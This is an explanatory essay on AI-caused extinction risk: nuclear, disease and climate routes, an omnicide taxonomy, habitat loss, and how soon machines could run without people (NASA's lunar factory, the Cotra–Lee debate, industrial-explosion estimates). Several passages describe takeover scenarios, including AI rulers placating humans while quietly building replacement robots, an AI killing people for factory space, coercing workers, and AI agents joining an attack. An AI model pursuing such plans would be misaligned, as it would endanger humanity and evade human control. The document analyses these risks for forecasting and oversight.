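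Buterin and the scenario's writers therefore disagree more about whether anybody will have a trustworthy AI than about air filters. If several groups have one, Buterin's recommendation to spread the technology so that no single AI gets far ahead makes sense. If nobody knows how to build one, spreading the technology produces more AIs that might cooperate against people. Buterin still thinks slowing the development of superintelligent AI would make everyone safer.

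### Why collapse is not extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis centers on the difference between collapse and extinction. People depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so an AI that could ruin the world's institutions would need another way to kill everyone who was left.

The probability of human extinction after an AI-driven disaster is 1 − Q, where Q is the probability that at least some humans survive it. Q can be high even if nearly everybody dies. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, notes in Scientific American that a few thousand could be enough to revive the species.

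Vermeer led the RAND study of this question, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change, but not whether it would try.

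An AI that used nuclear weapons against humanity could cause a catastrophe, but some people would survive. The nine nuclear powers have just over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI fired all of them at the places that would burn most, the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

The team did judge disease a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, and an AI would have to reach them some other way. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. If an AI had huge quantities made without inspectors noticing, the gases could make the whole Earth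 uninhabitable.

The sceptics' hypothesis therefore held up in only one of its three tests. The team still concluded that causing human extinction would be immensely difficult. An AI would need all four things on the team's list, from the objective of causing extinction to the ability to carry on without people. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. That is reasonable for the attacks the team studied, which all require careful coordination. It doesn't cover an industry that makes Earth uninhabitable as a side effect, which the climate case shows would happen if the industry changed the atmosphere enough.

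### Five answers to "who would do it?"

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which everyone is killed into five categories, according to who intended the killing: no one (an accident), a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI. Every case fits at least one category, and a case that fits several goes in the first that applies. The paper gives a story for each category.

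| Who intends to kill | What happens | How many die |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over farmland, and people starve | Most of those remaining |
| States | Automated border defences escalate into a world war | Almost everyone |
| Institutions | Robot companies fight governments, and one releases a disease | Most people |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack with AI in simulated worlds, then carry it out | Most or all people |
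| An AI | AI rulers build an economy that doesn't need people, then use living things as raw material | Everyone |

The last column matters because "omnicide", as Critch and Tsimerman define it, includes killing *almost* all humans. Only the final story clearly ends in extinction, though the fourth may too. The other three stop where the Sienickis would still ask what happens to the survivors. The taxonomy covers only killing, so it leaves out extinction through falling birth rates.

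The middle stories show how machines could outlast people without any AI having that goal. In the war between states, countries have automated their mines, factories and armies, and their drones keep fighting while the people they were defending die out. In the war between companies and governments, the companies' robots already mine and manufacture what they need to build more robots. Humans start both wars, so more obedient machines would not prevent them, though a treaty or a working hotline between governments might.

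### Would machines leave people room to live?

The first of Critch and Tsimerman's stories gives the simplest reason why machines might kill people without being hostile to them. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and then the main voters. Land earns more under solar panels than under crops, so farming shrinks. Pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up. People protest, but they have little money and few votes, and the robots treat those who turn violent as pests. Within a few years, most of the others starve. Humans have wiped out many species in much the same way, by clearing forests for farms. In the race ending, too, Consensus-1 kills people because they are in the way of its factories.

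Rapid growth in machine industry could kill most people within a couple of decades if it stayed on Earth, even if no machine intended it. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines started at humanity's current rate, doubled their energy use every year and got it from nuclear fission or fusion, their waste heat would equal about 1% of that sunlight after six years. This would warm the planet by very roughly two degrees Celsius. After four more years, the warming would be ten degrees or more. Solar panels would add much less heat, but they would compete with farms for land.

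The first reason to hope for better is that sparing people might take very few resources. Earth catches just under half a billionth of the sun's light. An AI with collectors all round the sun, like the one at the end of the race scenario, could leave Earth its full share and lose almost no energy. But Consensus-1 kills people in 2030, before it moves into space, when all its factories are still on Earth. Leaving people half the land at that stage would be a much larger sacrifice, though a brief one. If the machine economy doubled every year, giving up half its land might set it back by about one year, a very short delay for an AI that expects to last for billions of years. An AI in a race with a rival might still decide that it could not wait.

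The fact that sparing people would take few resources helps only if the AI cares about them at least a little. An AI that gave them no weight would take the last half-billionth too. Even a slight concern might not save anybody, because the AI could satisfy it in another way. Consensus-1, for example, values something about humans, but it keeps brain scans and breeds cheerful imitations instead of keeping people alive.

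Trade would protect people less than it might seem. Economists point out that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. This shows that people would have something to sell, but not that they could earn enough to live on. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that much land would supply an average of at least 10 kilowatts, about a hundred times the power a person gets from food. If land went to the highest bidder, a worker could afford the land that grows their food only if their work was worth more to the machines than everything the machines could run on 10 kilowatts. People could still live well by owning land or shares, but only while the machines respected their property. In the race scenario, a few human industries are still trading with the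 robots in 2029, the year before human extinction.

Habitat loss is therefore a better argument that people would lose most of the Earth than that all of them would die. A reserve for a million people would need only about one eight-thousandth of the world's cropland, along with clean air and a tolerable climate. Habitat loss would lead to extinction only if every AI with the power to protect such a reserve declined to do so. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident refused to take part, which suggests that a large population of AI systems might not be unanimous. Their refusal did not stop the attack, though, and a reserve would need protectors strong enough to defend it.

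The remaining reason to spare people is that machines may still need their labour, but this protects people only while the need lasts. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, AI rulers keep the surviving humans comfortable and entertained while quietly building robots to replace them, and turn on the humans only when the robots can run the economy alone.

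## What machines would need to keep running without people

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, uses "self-sufficiency" for the point at which AI systems and their machinery could keep copying themselves without people. This is roughly the moment that Critch and Tsimerman's AI rulers wait for. Reaching it depends on what people have built as well as on how capable AI is. For example, an AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but if the owners still employed people to do it, there would be no robots there to take over if those people died.

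Cotra thinks such gaps would close quickly. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

Her definition also requires more than survival. AI systems could make some extra copies of themselves by running more efficient software on the same chips, but further growth would need more chips, buildings and power. Machines that only replaced what broke would not meet her definition but could still outlast people, although even replacement takes most of an industrial economy.

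### From the power station to the robot

Electricity would fail first. According to The Straight Dope's answer to a reader, *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, many coal plants would probably shut down automatically within 12 to 18 hours if nobody was in the control room. Operators there respond to minor warnings, such as ash that needs flushing, and serious ones, such as overheated steam or a shortage of coal. Nuclear plants typically run for about 500 days between refuellings, but they need a working grid to take their power, and most reactors would shut themselves down when the grid collapsed.

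This is one writer's estimate, and it assumes that nothing replaces the operators. AI software could monitor a coal plant's steam temperature, but it would need machines to deliver the coal and clear the ash. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries would need no fuel deliveries and could run until an essential part failed. An AI that had prepared this way might keep running for months or years instead of hours. It would still need robots to repair storm damage, cut back trees and replace transformers, the largest of which weigh hundreds of tonnes and take years to obtain even now.

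Data centres usually have backup batteries that last a few minutes and diesel generators with fuel for one to three days. They also need cooling, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. If the pumps stop while the power stays on, a densely packed hall can overheat within minutes, and the servers shut down. The building deteriorates more slowly, as filters clog and the roof starts to leak.

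Computer chips can last for years. If 5% of them failed each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about thirteen years. An AI that kept the power on would have at least that long to restart chip production, though it would have less computing power each year.

Making new chips requires a chip factory, or fab. The most advanced fabs print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, made only by the Dutch company ASML. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Even robots that could run a fab perfectly couldn't keep it running after its lithography machines wore out, unless they could also do the work of ASML and its suppliers.

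The suppliers depend on mines. Cotra mentions the specialised mines that produce very pure quartz. Refiners can make silicon from more ordinary quartz, but the silicon is melted in crucibles made of the very pure quartz, and the crucibles wear out. Much of this very pure quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Fabs also use copper, tungsten and dozens of other elements from several continents, so machines would need ships, ports, lorries and fuel to transport these materials.

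Robots would have to do all this work, and robots need chips, motors, batteries and electricity. The chain would therefore depend on its own products, and a lasting break anywhere in it would eventually stop everything. Cotra adds that to last for centuries, machines would have to deal with geomagnetic storms and the heat and pollution from their own industry.

### NASA's lunar factory

Engineers began to study such loops seriously when NASA considered building one on the Moon. In 1979 Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, said in a speech that machines able to copy themselves could make the resources of the solar system affordable. He believed the technology already existed and engineers could finish developing the machines in about a decade. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives an example from a NASA working group, in which a 100-ton factory on the Moon would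 need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells if it could not copy itself, but less than twenty if it could.

NASA paid for a ten-week study in the summer of 1980. Its leaders privately decided to avoid fully self-replicating machines because the subject was controversial, but Frosch visited in the third week and insisted that the study cover them. Four participants then formed their own team and designed a factory, which was published in the study's final report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982).

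Spacecraft would land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Robots would melt the soil into a paved floor, then dig up more soil around the edge and carry it to the factory. The factory would extract the useful elements, make parts and assemble them into machines. A canopy of solar cells would cover the site. Freitas and Zachary (1981) give the first factory a diameter of 120 metres and a nominal power supply of 1.7 megawatts. After a year of setting up, it would make 100 tons of its own machinery a year, enough for one copy of itself. The team estimated that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. A memory stick can hold that much today, but somebody would first have to work out the instructions.

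The team's central problem was closure, the share of its own parts and materials that such a system can make without outside supply. They divided it into three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can turn local materials into every part it needs, energy closure if it can power all this work, and information closure if it can control the work by itself. A lunar factory that people steered from Earth would lack information closure even if it made every part. The factory must also make enough of each part, and make them fast enough.

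Earlier studies had concluded that space factories could reach 90–96% closure, but those factories would make other products, not copies of themselves. The remaining 4–10% would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make. Freitas and Gilbreath give microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples, all of which a robot needs.

They also calculated how much soil the factory would have to process. For each element, the extraction ratio R is the number of kilograms of soil that contain enough of it for one kilogram of machinery:

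R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the factory extracts, which the team set at 93%. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, so machinery that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so machinery with one gram of copper per kilogram would need about 75 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The same soil can supply several elements in turn, so the element that is scarcest relative to the machinery's needs determines the ratio for the whole factory.

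| Machinery to be made | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram of machinery, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |
| A mix based on average American use of materials, without fuels | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| A fuller list based on American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

All three reached more than 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The last few percent required ten to a thousand times as much digging, and the team suggested that importing them might be cheaper. These figures don't apply to Earth, which has much richer ores than the Moon, but the last few percent would probably still take disproportionate effort, because many of those inputs need a mine or an industry of their own. The figures also cover only chemical elements, and a factory with enough iron and chromium could still be unable to make a ball bearing.

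Freitas and Gilbreath give a condition for whether a factory can make all its own parts. Making a part may require a new machine, which contains new kinds of part, which require further machines. If each kind of part adds an average of one or more new kinds, the list never ends and the factory cannot make them all. If each adds fewer than one, the list is finite. Suppose a factory starts with 10,000 kinds of part and each adds an average of r new kinds, where r is less than 1. The total is then 10,000 × (1 + r + r² + …), or 10,000 / (1 − r). The factory needs 20,000 kinds if r is 0.5, and 100,000 if r is 0.9. Simple designs that use the same screws and motors throughout keep r low.

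The world economy already makes all its own machines, so the list of what they need must be finite, but that economy also depends on human workers. Freitas and Gilbreath said that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. Their own design shows that it can't be very small, because some equipment stops working well when shrunk too far. Freitas and Zachary put the smallest practical plant for separating minerals with acid at about a ton, and the 100-ton seed needed two slightly larger plants.

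Later work on lunar industry disagrees about how much closure is needed at the start. *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats nearly full closure, including the tools that make each part, as the most critical requirement. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes starting well below full closure and working up to it. In its simple model, this takes as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over about twenty years, with people operating the machines remotely at first. The two positions are compatible as long as people on Earth can send the missing parts. For machines meant to outlast people, the gradual approach works only if they reach full closure before their suppliers die, or afterwards while stored parts last.

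Nobody has built a factory like the one NASA studied, so Frosch's forecast of a decade was much too short. It was hardly a fair test, though, because NASA's new leaders chose not to fund the team's plan and nobody else paid for it. The team had proposed starting with a computer and a pair of robot arms that would assemble another set from ready-made modules. Later stages would use smaller and smaller components, until the arms were building the machines that made the parts.

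### When a fleet can hold its size

A fleet of robots keeps its size if it gains at least as many robots as it loses. Let N be the number of robots, b the number of new robots each one adds per year, averaged over the whole fleet, and L the number of years a robot lasts. In a fleet of mixed ages, about N / L robots wear out each year and b × N new ones join. The gains cover the losses only if

b × L ≥ 1

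Each robot must, on average, build at least one replacement during its working life. The robots in *R.U.R.* can last twenty years, but they build no replacements, so they die out.

If each robot builds an average of 0.1 new robots a year, a fleet of one million builds 100,000 a year. If robots last ten years, about 100,000 wear out each year and the fleet stays the same size. If they last only two years, about 500,000 wear out in the first year, and the fleet shrinks to 600,000 after one year, 360,000 after two and about 6,000 after ten. To survive with two-year robots, the fleet would have to build 0.5 new robots per robot each year.

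Even 0.1 is harder to reach than it looks, because the average includes the many robots that would be doing other work, such as repairing power lines or running fabs. If one robot in ten worked in robot production, from the mine to the assembly line, each of those would have to produce the equivalent of one complete robot a year. Repairs help by raising L, but they also use labour and spare parts. The parts must be made at least as fast as they wear out. If a motor lasts two years, the fleet has to replace half its motors every year.

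Closure matters here because b can suddenly drop to zero. If each robot in the steady fleet of a million weighs 60 kilograms and the fleet can make 99% of that weight, the missing 1%, perhaps some of the chips, comes to 600 grams per robot. Building 100,000 robots a year uses 60 tonnes of these parts, so a stock of 600 tonnes lasts ten years. Production then stops, even though the robots can still make 99% of each robot, and the last ones wear out about ten years later. A fleet that doubled in size every year would use up the same stock in its first year.

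At 99.9% closure, the stock of parts the fleet can't make would last a century. Recycling would have a similar effect, since a fleet that recovered nine-tenths of these parts from worn-out robots would need only a tenth as many from the warehouse. Neither would keep the fleet going forever, but AI systems would have a long time to work out how to make chips. A fleet that started at 99% closure would fail only if it couldn't learn to make the remaining parts before the stock ran out.

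### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

The magazine Asterisk brought Cotra and Lee together after they argued about self-sufficient AI on Twitter. Cotra thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, and says in her essay that it might exist within five. Lee gives a median estimate of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, expects physical technology to spread slowly even when it works. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that bring people lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough. Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and nobody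 could predict how long the rest would take. Lee thinks humanoid robots still lack the hands and endurance of a human body. Once a working prototype has both, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

Cotra suspects that the main weakness of humanoid robots is their software. If she is right, better AI could make existing bodies useful, and the number of bodies would matter most. She asked Lee whether they should extrapolate a yearly doubling in production, as people do for solar panels, once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is very predictable once it has started, but said that making more robots would not solve the problem of repairs.

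### Repairs and the last one percent

Lee describes a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week of work because a motor in its elbow has worn out. No company could run such a robot at a profit. Human bodies, by comparison, can work for decades and heal their own cuts.

This is a strong argument that companies will be slow to replace their workers, but a weaker one about what machines could do after people had died, because robots would no longer have to be cheaper than human workers. They would only have to supply more labour than their repairs used. If Lee's robot needed one robot-day of labour each week, including the labour of making the new motor, the fleet would spend a seventh of its working time on repairs. If it needed seven robot-days, repairs would take up all of the fleet's time. Lee conceded that an AI civilisation that needed only a thousand bodies could manage with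 robots that broke down every week.

He also expects people and robots to keep working side by side for a long time. A simple robot bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid if a person puts the box of parts next to it. Companies would then automate 95–99% of a job, hire people for the rest and expand the whole operation. Freitas and Zachary describe an old example that supports him. In 1980, the Japanese manufacturer Fujitsu Fanuc announced a factory in which robots would build other robots. It was supposed to be the first "unmanned" factory in its industry, but the company planned to employ 100 people there, rising to 200 as output grew.

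Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about the thousands of minor supplies that no company has much reason to automate one by one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over this work, and she compares them to language models. Programmers had to automate arithmetic and chess separately, but coding, conversation and essay writing all became possible at about the same time, because companies trained one kind of model on a very broad range of material. She thinks training robots on a broad range of physical tasks could have the same result. If general-purpose robots worked, the same robot could do many different jobs. Without them, somebody would have to automate each small supplier separately, and missing a single one could stop the production loop.

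### Tacit knowledge

Chip production also depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine.

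Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese technician's job is profitable. She added that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first reply depends on how much money companies could make by automating fabs, and Lee wasn't sure it was much. Removing the staff would save their salaries, but he doubted that it would make a fab run dramatically faster, and he assumed that most routine work in fabs was already automatic. Collier pointed out that a lack of trained people is a common obstacle to building fabs in America. Cotra added that AI companies were already asking TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, for more than it could easily supply. If a shortage of skilled people limits how many fabs the world can build, automating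 their skills would be worth far more than their salaries. Lee accepted that more fabs would be profitable, and by the end he agreed that companies would push for this kind of automation. He remained unsure whether it would bring big gains, because the scarce expertise might be the kind that is hard to write down.

Cotra's second reply assumes that the machines have time as well as intelligence. An AI can read every manual in a day, but a batch of advanced chips takes months to go through a fab, so trial and error would be slow. At the invented failure rate of 5% a year, about a fifth of the old chips would still work after thirty years, so even a very slow restart might succeed if the machines could keep the electricity on and their robots working in the meantime. With robots like Lee's, whose elbows fail after a week, keeping the robots working would be much harder than keeping the electricity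 on.

### How many people the machines still need

Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed, though neither had counted. Cotra would like someone to map the whole system, work out how many people could die today without affecting the AI, and track how that number changes.

Her weaker milestone is a society in which an AI directs human workers through earpieces. The AI would supply the expertise, so workers would not need prior experience in a fab. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

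Cotra suggested that a thousand human workers might be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots and did only the odd jobs the robots couldn't. Lee replied that such jobs are scattered across the world. If a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. He wasn't sure whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions of people, but he was confident it would be more than thousands. His objection applies most strongly to an AI that tries to keep the present world economy going. An AI that maintained only its own chips and power supply could abandon most telephone poles and might do without the mine in Chile, but it would still need some mines.

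The number of human workers an AI needs matters for takeover. An AI that needs tens of millions needs the cooperation of something like a country, but if it needed only a thousand, Cotra says, a small group of willing or coerced people could be enough. Cotra expects no clear point at which machines become fully self-sufficient, because for a while people will still do some tasks among large numbers of robots, and nobody will be sure whether the machines could manage without them.

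### Routes without robots

Both forecasts focus mainly on robots, but machines might become self-sufficient in another way. Lee suggested that steel and plastic might not be able to match the human body. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but engineers are far from building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Similarly, a self-healing hand may require a different kind of technology from any that factories now use.

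Cotra saw this as a reason to think that AI might skip robots altogether. Superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. In her essay, she imagines AI eventually running inside microscopic machines like bacteria, which could reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Lee accepted that a smart enough AI would probably find some solution, but he thought the new technology could take decades to develop.

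A very small system can have full closure, as bacteria do. But bacteria don't run AI systems, and no one has made a microbe that builds computer chips or replaces them. Using microbes would avoid the need for most of the mines, chip factories and spare parts, but it would require several discoveries that nobody has made. There is also no trend to extrapolate, as there may soon be for robots. Cotra argues that this route is hard to rule out, and she and Lee disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than people could invent radically new technology.

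### What would change their minds

Collier asked both of them what they would look for over the next two or three years. Cotra wanted one graph showing how fast robot hands are improving and another showing how fast companies are making humanoid robots. If robots still lack good hands, she would want to know whether engineers could build one for $100 million or don't know how to build one at all. She would also watch general-purpose robot software and would expect the robot route to take longer if it stagnated.

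Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, and especially how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable robots would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if their hands were clumsy, because they could still do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

If specialised robots spread quickly through fabs, mines and power stations while companies made few humanoids, Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficiency, since machines would be doing more of the work. Lee would take the lack of humanoids as a sign that people were still doing essential work that would be hard for AI to replace. Cotra's map of who does what could help to settle this. It would have to record which human tasks would stop production as well as how many there were, because a fab that had automated 99%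 of its work might still stop on the first night without its technicians.

Cotra also suggests watching the AI systems themselves for signs that they are trying to become less dependent on people, which a system trying to take over would probably do. Companies could test the machinery more directly by keeping everyone out of a power station, a chip factory or a robot repair shop for a month and recording what stopped first, with people ready to step in if it became dangerous.

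## How fast robots could build more robots

A fleet of robots grows if each robot builds more than one replacement during its working life, and a larger fleet can build more robots each year. If the robots also built the factories, mines and power stations needed for robot production, growth would not have to wait for human workers. Researchers call the resulting accelerating growth in physical production an *industrial explosion*.

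How fast the number of robots grows affects how long machines would depend on people. If the number doubled every year, 100,000 robots would become about 100 million in ten years. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, and at that pace the same growth would take sixty years.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar give the six-year figure as a rough estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought. They expect three stages: people working under AI direction, then autonomous factories, then very small machines. They think this process would start later than the rapid improvement of AI and move more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but making millions of robots takes years.

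### People working under AI direction

In the first stage, AI makes human workers more productive by directing them through phones or other devices, as in the society that Cotra and Lee discussed. This stage needs no new robots, so it could begin early. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
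| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers move to physical work after AI takes over their jobs |

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to about 10. According to a forum summary of the paper, this could happen within a few years.

The multiplication probably counts some gains twice, because top firms owe part of their lead to having better workers and better equipment. Tenfold output would also need far more materials and power. A steelworker who works twice as fast uses twice as much ore, which mines would have to supply.

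### Autonomous factories

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar expect whole sets of factories, not single robots, to copy themselves. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, because they would have to use equipment designed for people.

They estimate the first doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's hardware and plenty of AI that can control it as well as people control their bodies.

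One method estimates how quickly factories could double by comparing their annual output with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output had been more buildings and equipment, they would have needed about two years to double their stock. The calculation ignores the cost of human labour, but Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh this. They also think AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

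The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, because robot makers would eventually have to build new factories, and rushing would add heavily to their costs. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

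They trust the second method less. It values a robot's work at human wages, which would fall once millions of robots competed for the same jobs. Outside investment could also push growth above the rate that robots' own earnings would allow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which arrives at a similar payback time, points out that such high returns would attract large amounts of money into robot production. Machines that had outlived people would have no outside investors, so only the first method, based on how fast equipment can produce more equipment, would apply to them.

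Davidson and Hadshar give inconsistent estimates of the first doubling time, around a year in their main text but "a few years" at the end of their appendix. In the appendix, they also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

### Why later doublings might be quicker

Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. If robots cost half as much to make, the same fleet could build twice as many each year, and the growth rate would double. Across the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production. Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy data for robots and guess that it would take between one and five doublings.

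Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every third doubling. The first three doublings take twelve months each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. The robot fleet reaches 512 times its original size in five and a quarter years, rather than the nine it would take at a constant growth rate. If this pattern never ended, an infinite number of doublings would fit into six years, so some physical limit must end it.

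Davidson and Hadshar extend such curves until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth. That would power 100 trillion humanoids, about a billion times as many as people had built by 2025. Their middle estimate of the doubling time at that point is a few hours, and their shortest is less than a second. No factory could assemble a robot in less than a second, let alone build another factory, so the curves cannot hold that far.

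For the third stage, Davidson and Hadshar rely on biology instead. Small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area for their weight and can absorb materials more quickly. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Davidson and Hadshar think very small machines might eventually double in days or weeks. But fruit flies live on fruit that took a tree months to grow, while a machine economy would have to make all its own parts. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that nobody can program a fly to follow arbitrary instructions. The comparison shows that something with a brain can reproduce quickly, but it gives little idea of when anyone could build an industry that does the same.

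### An estimate from American industry

A factory can't double on its own if the mines and power stations that supply it stay the same size. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) therefore covers the whole supply chain. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. He argues that such AI could also operate robots, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, and AI would only need to replace the operator.

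Binder uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others. Companion tables record each industry's equipment and buildings. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest growth an economy described this way could sustain if it reinvested everything.

The idea is easier to see with a single industry and invented numbers. Suppose an industry makes $100 worth of machinery a year. It uses up $50 of this as parts and materials, and it needs $80 worth of machinery to do the work, a tenth of which wears out each year. After replacing the worn-out $8, it has $42 left for expansion:

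growth rate = (100 − 50 − 8) / 80 = 0.525 per year

The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate, which here gives about 1.3 years. Binder does this calculation for all the industries at once to find the mix in which they can all grow at the same rate.

His more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the costs and delays one at a time. These results assume that plants run around the clock, with realistic breaks for maintenance. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

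| Added to the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption of nearly half the output available for growth | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Today's economy grows much more slowly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

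Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that one computer server can replace more than a hundred workers. He writes in his article that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in his technical results, that increase lengthens the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.5 years with plants running around the clock. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards, but the expensive, unreliable robots that Timothy Lee expects would slow it noticeably.

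In other ways he is cautious. He assumes no new technology and keeps production methods designed for human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* relaxes the second assumption and estimates doubling times of four to eight months. An automated economy could do without offices, and it could build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because a machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment when output doubles every year. It could also return to older methods like those of American industry in 1947, which used more workers and less machinery for the same output. That would be an advantage if robot labour cost almost nothing.

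The economy couldn't start growing at these rates immediately. Machinery is about 1% of American output today but would be about 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculates how quickly industry could make this change while people kept their present standard of living. Electricity is the slowest important sector, taking about four years to double its output and about two more to double it again. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

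These results make a tenfold gain from AI-directed workers within a few years hard to believe. Even a fully automated economy would need about six years to quadruple its electricity supply. An appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives utilities' current capacity use as 73%, so better management of existing power stations could add only a little over a third. Industry would have to use energy far more efficiently to make up the difference.

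### How many humanoids people could make

Binder's timeline starts when AI can already do human work, whereas the research organisation Epoch AI examined what manufacturers could do starting from today. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that yearly production had been doubling every six months.

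Reaching 10 million robots a year would require a 625-fold increase, or about 9.3 doublings. At six months per doubling, this would take 4.6 years, and production would reach 10 million around 2030. Increasing the doubling time to twelve months would delay that date by about five years, to around 2035.

The six-month trend is a poor guide to which date is right. It comes from a period when production grew from hundreds to thousands, and adding a few thousand robots is much easier than adding a few million. Most buyers also wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots could do little useful work. If production kept doubling every six months until 2035, companies would make almost 17 billion humanoids that year, about two for every living person. Denain and Rivière give the trend some weight, since companies have not yet invested much in automated production lines. They consider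 four-legged robots a more reliable example. Companies made about 81,000 of these in 2025, for uses such as inspection and security, and production was doubling every ten months. Production of robotic arms, a much older industry, was doubling about every eight years.

A sudden improvement in robots' abilities would completely change demand, so Denain and Rivière looked at how fast industries had grown in emergencies. American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War emergency and 2.8 a year once it began. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. If such a shock arrived at the end of 2027, when humanoid production had reached about 200,000 a year, wartime growth would raise production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

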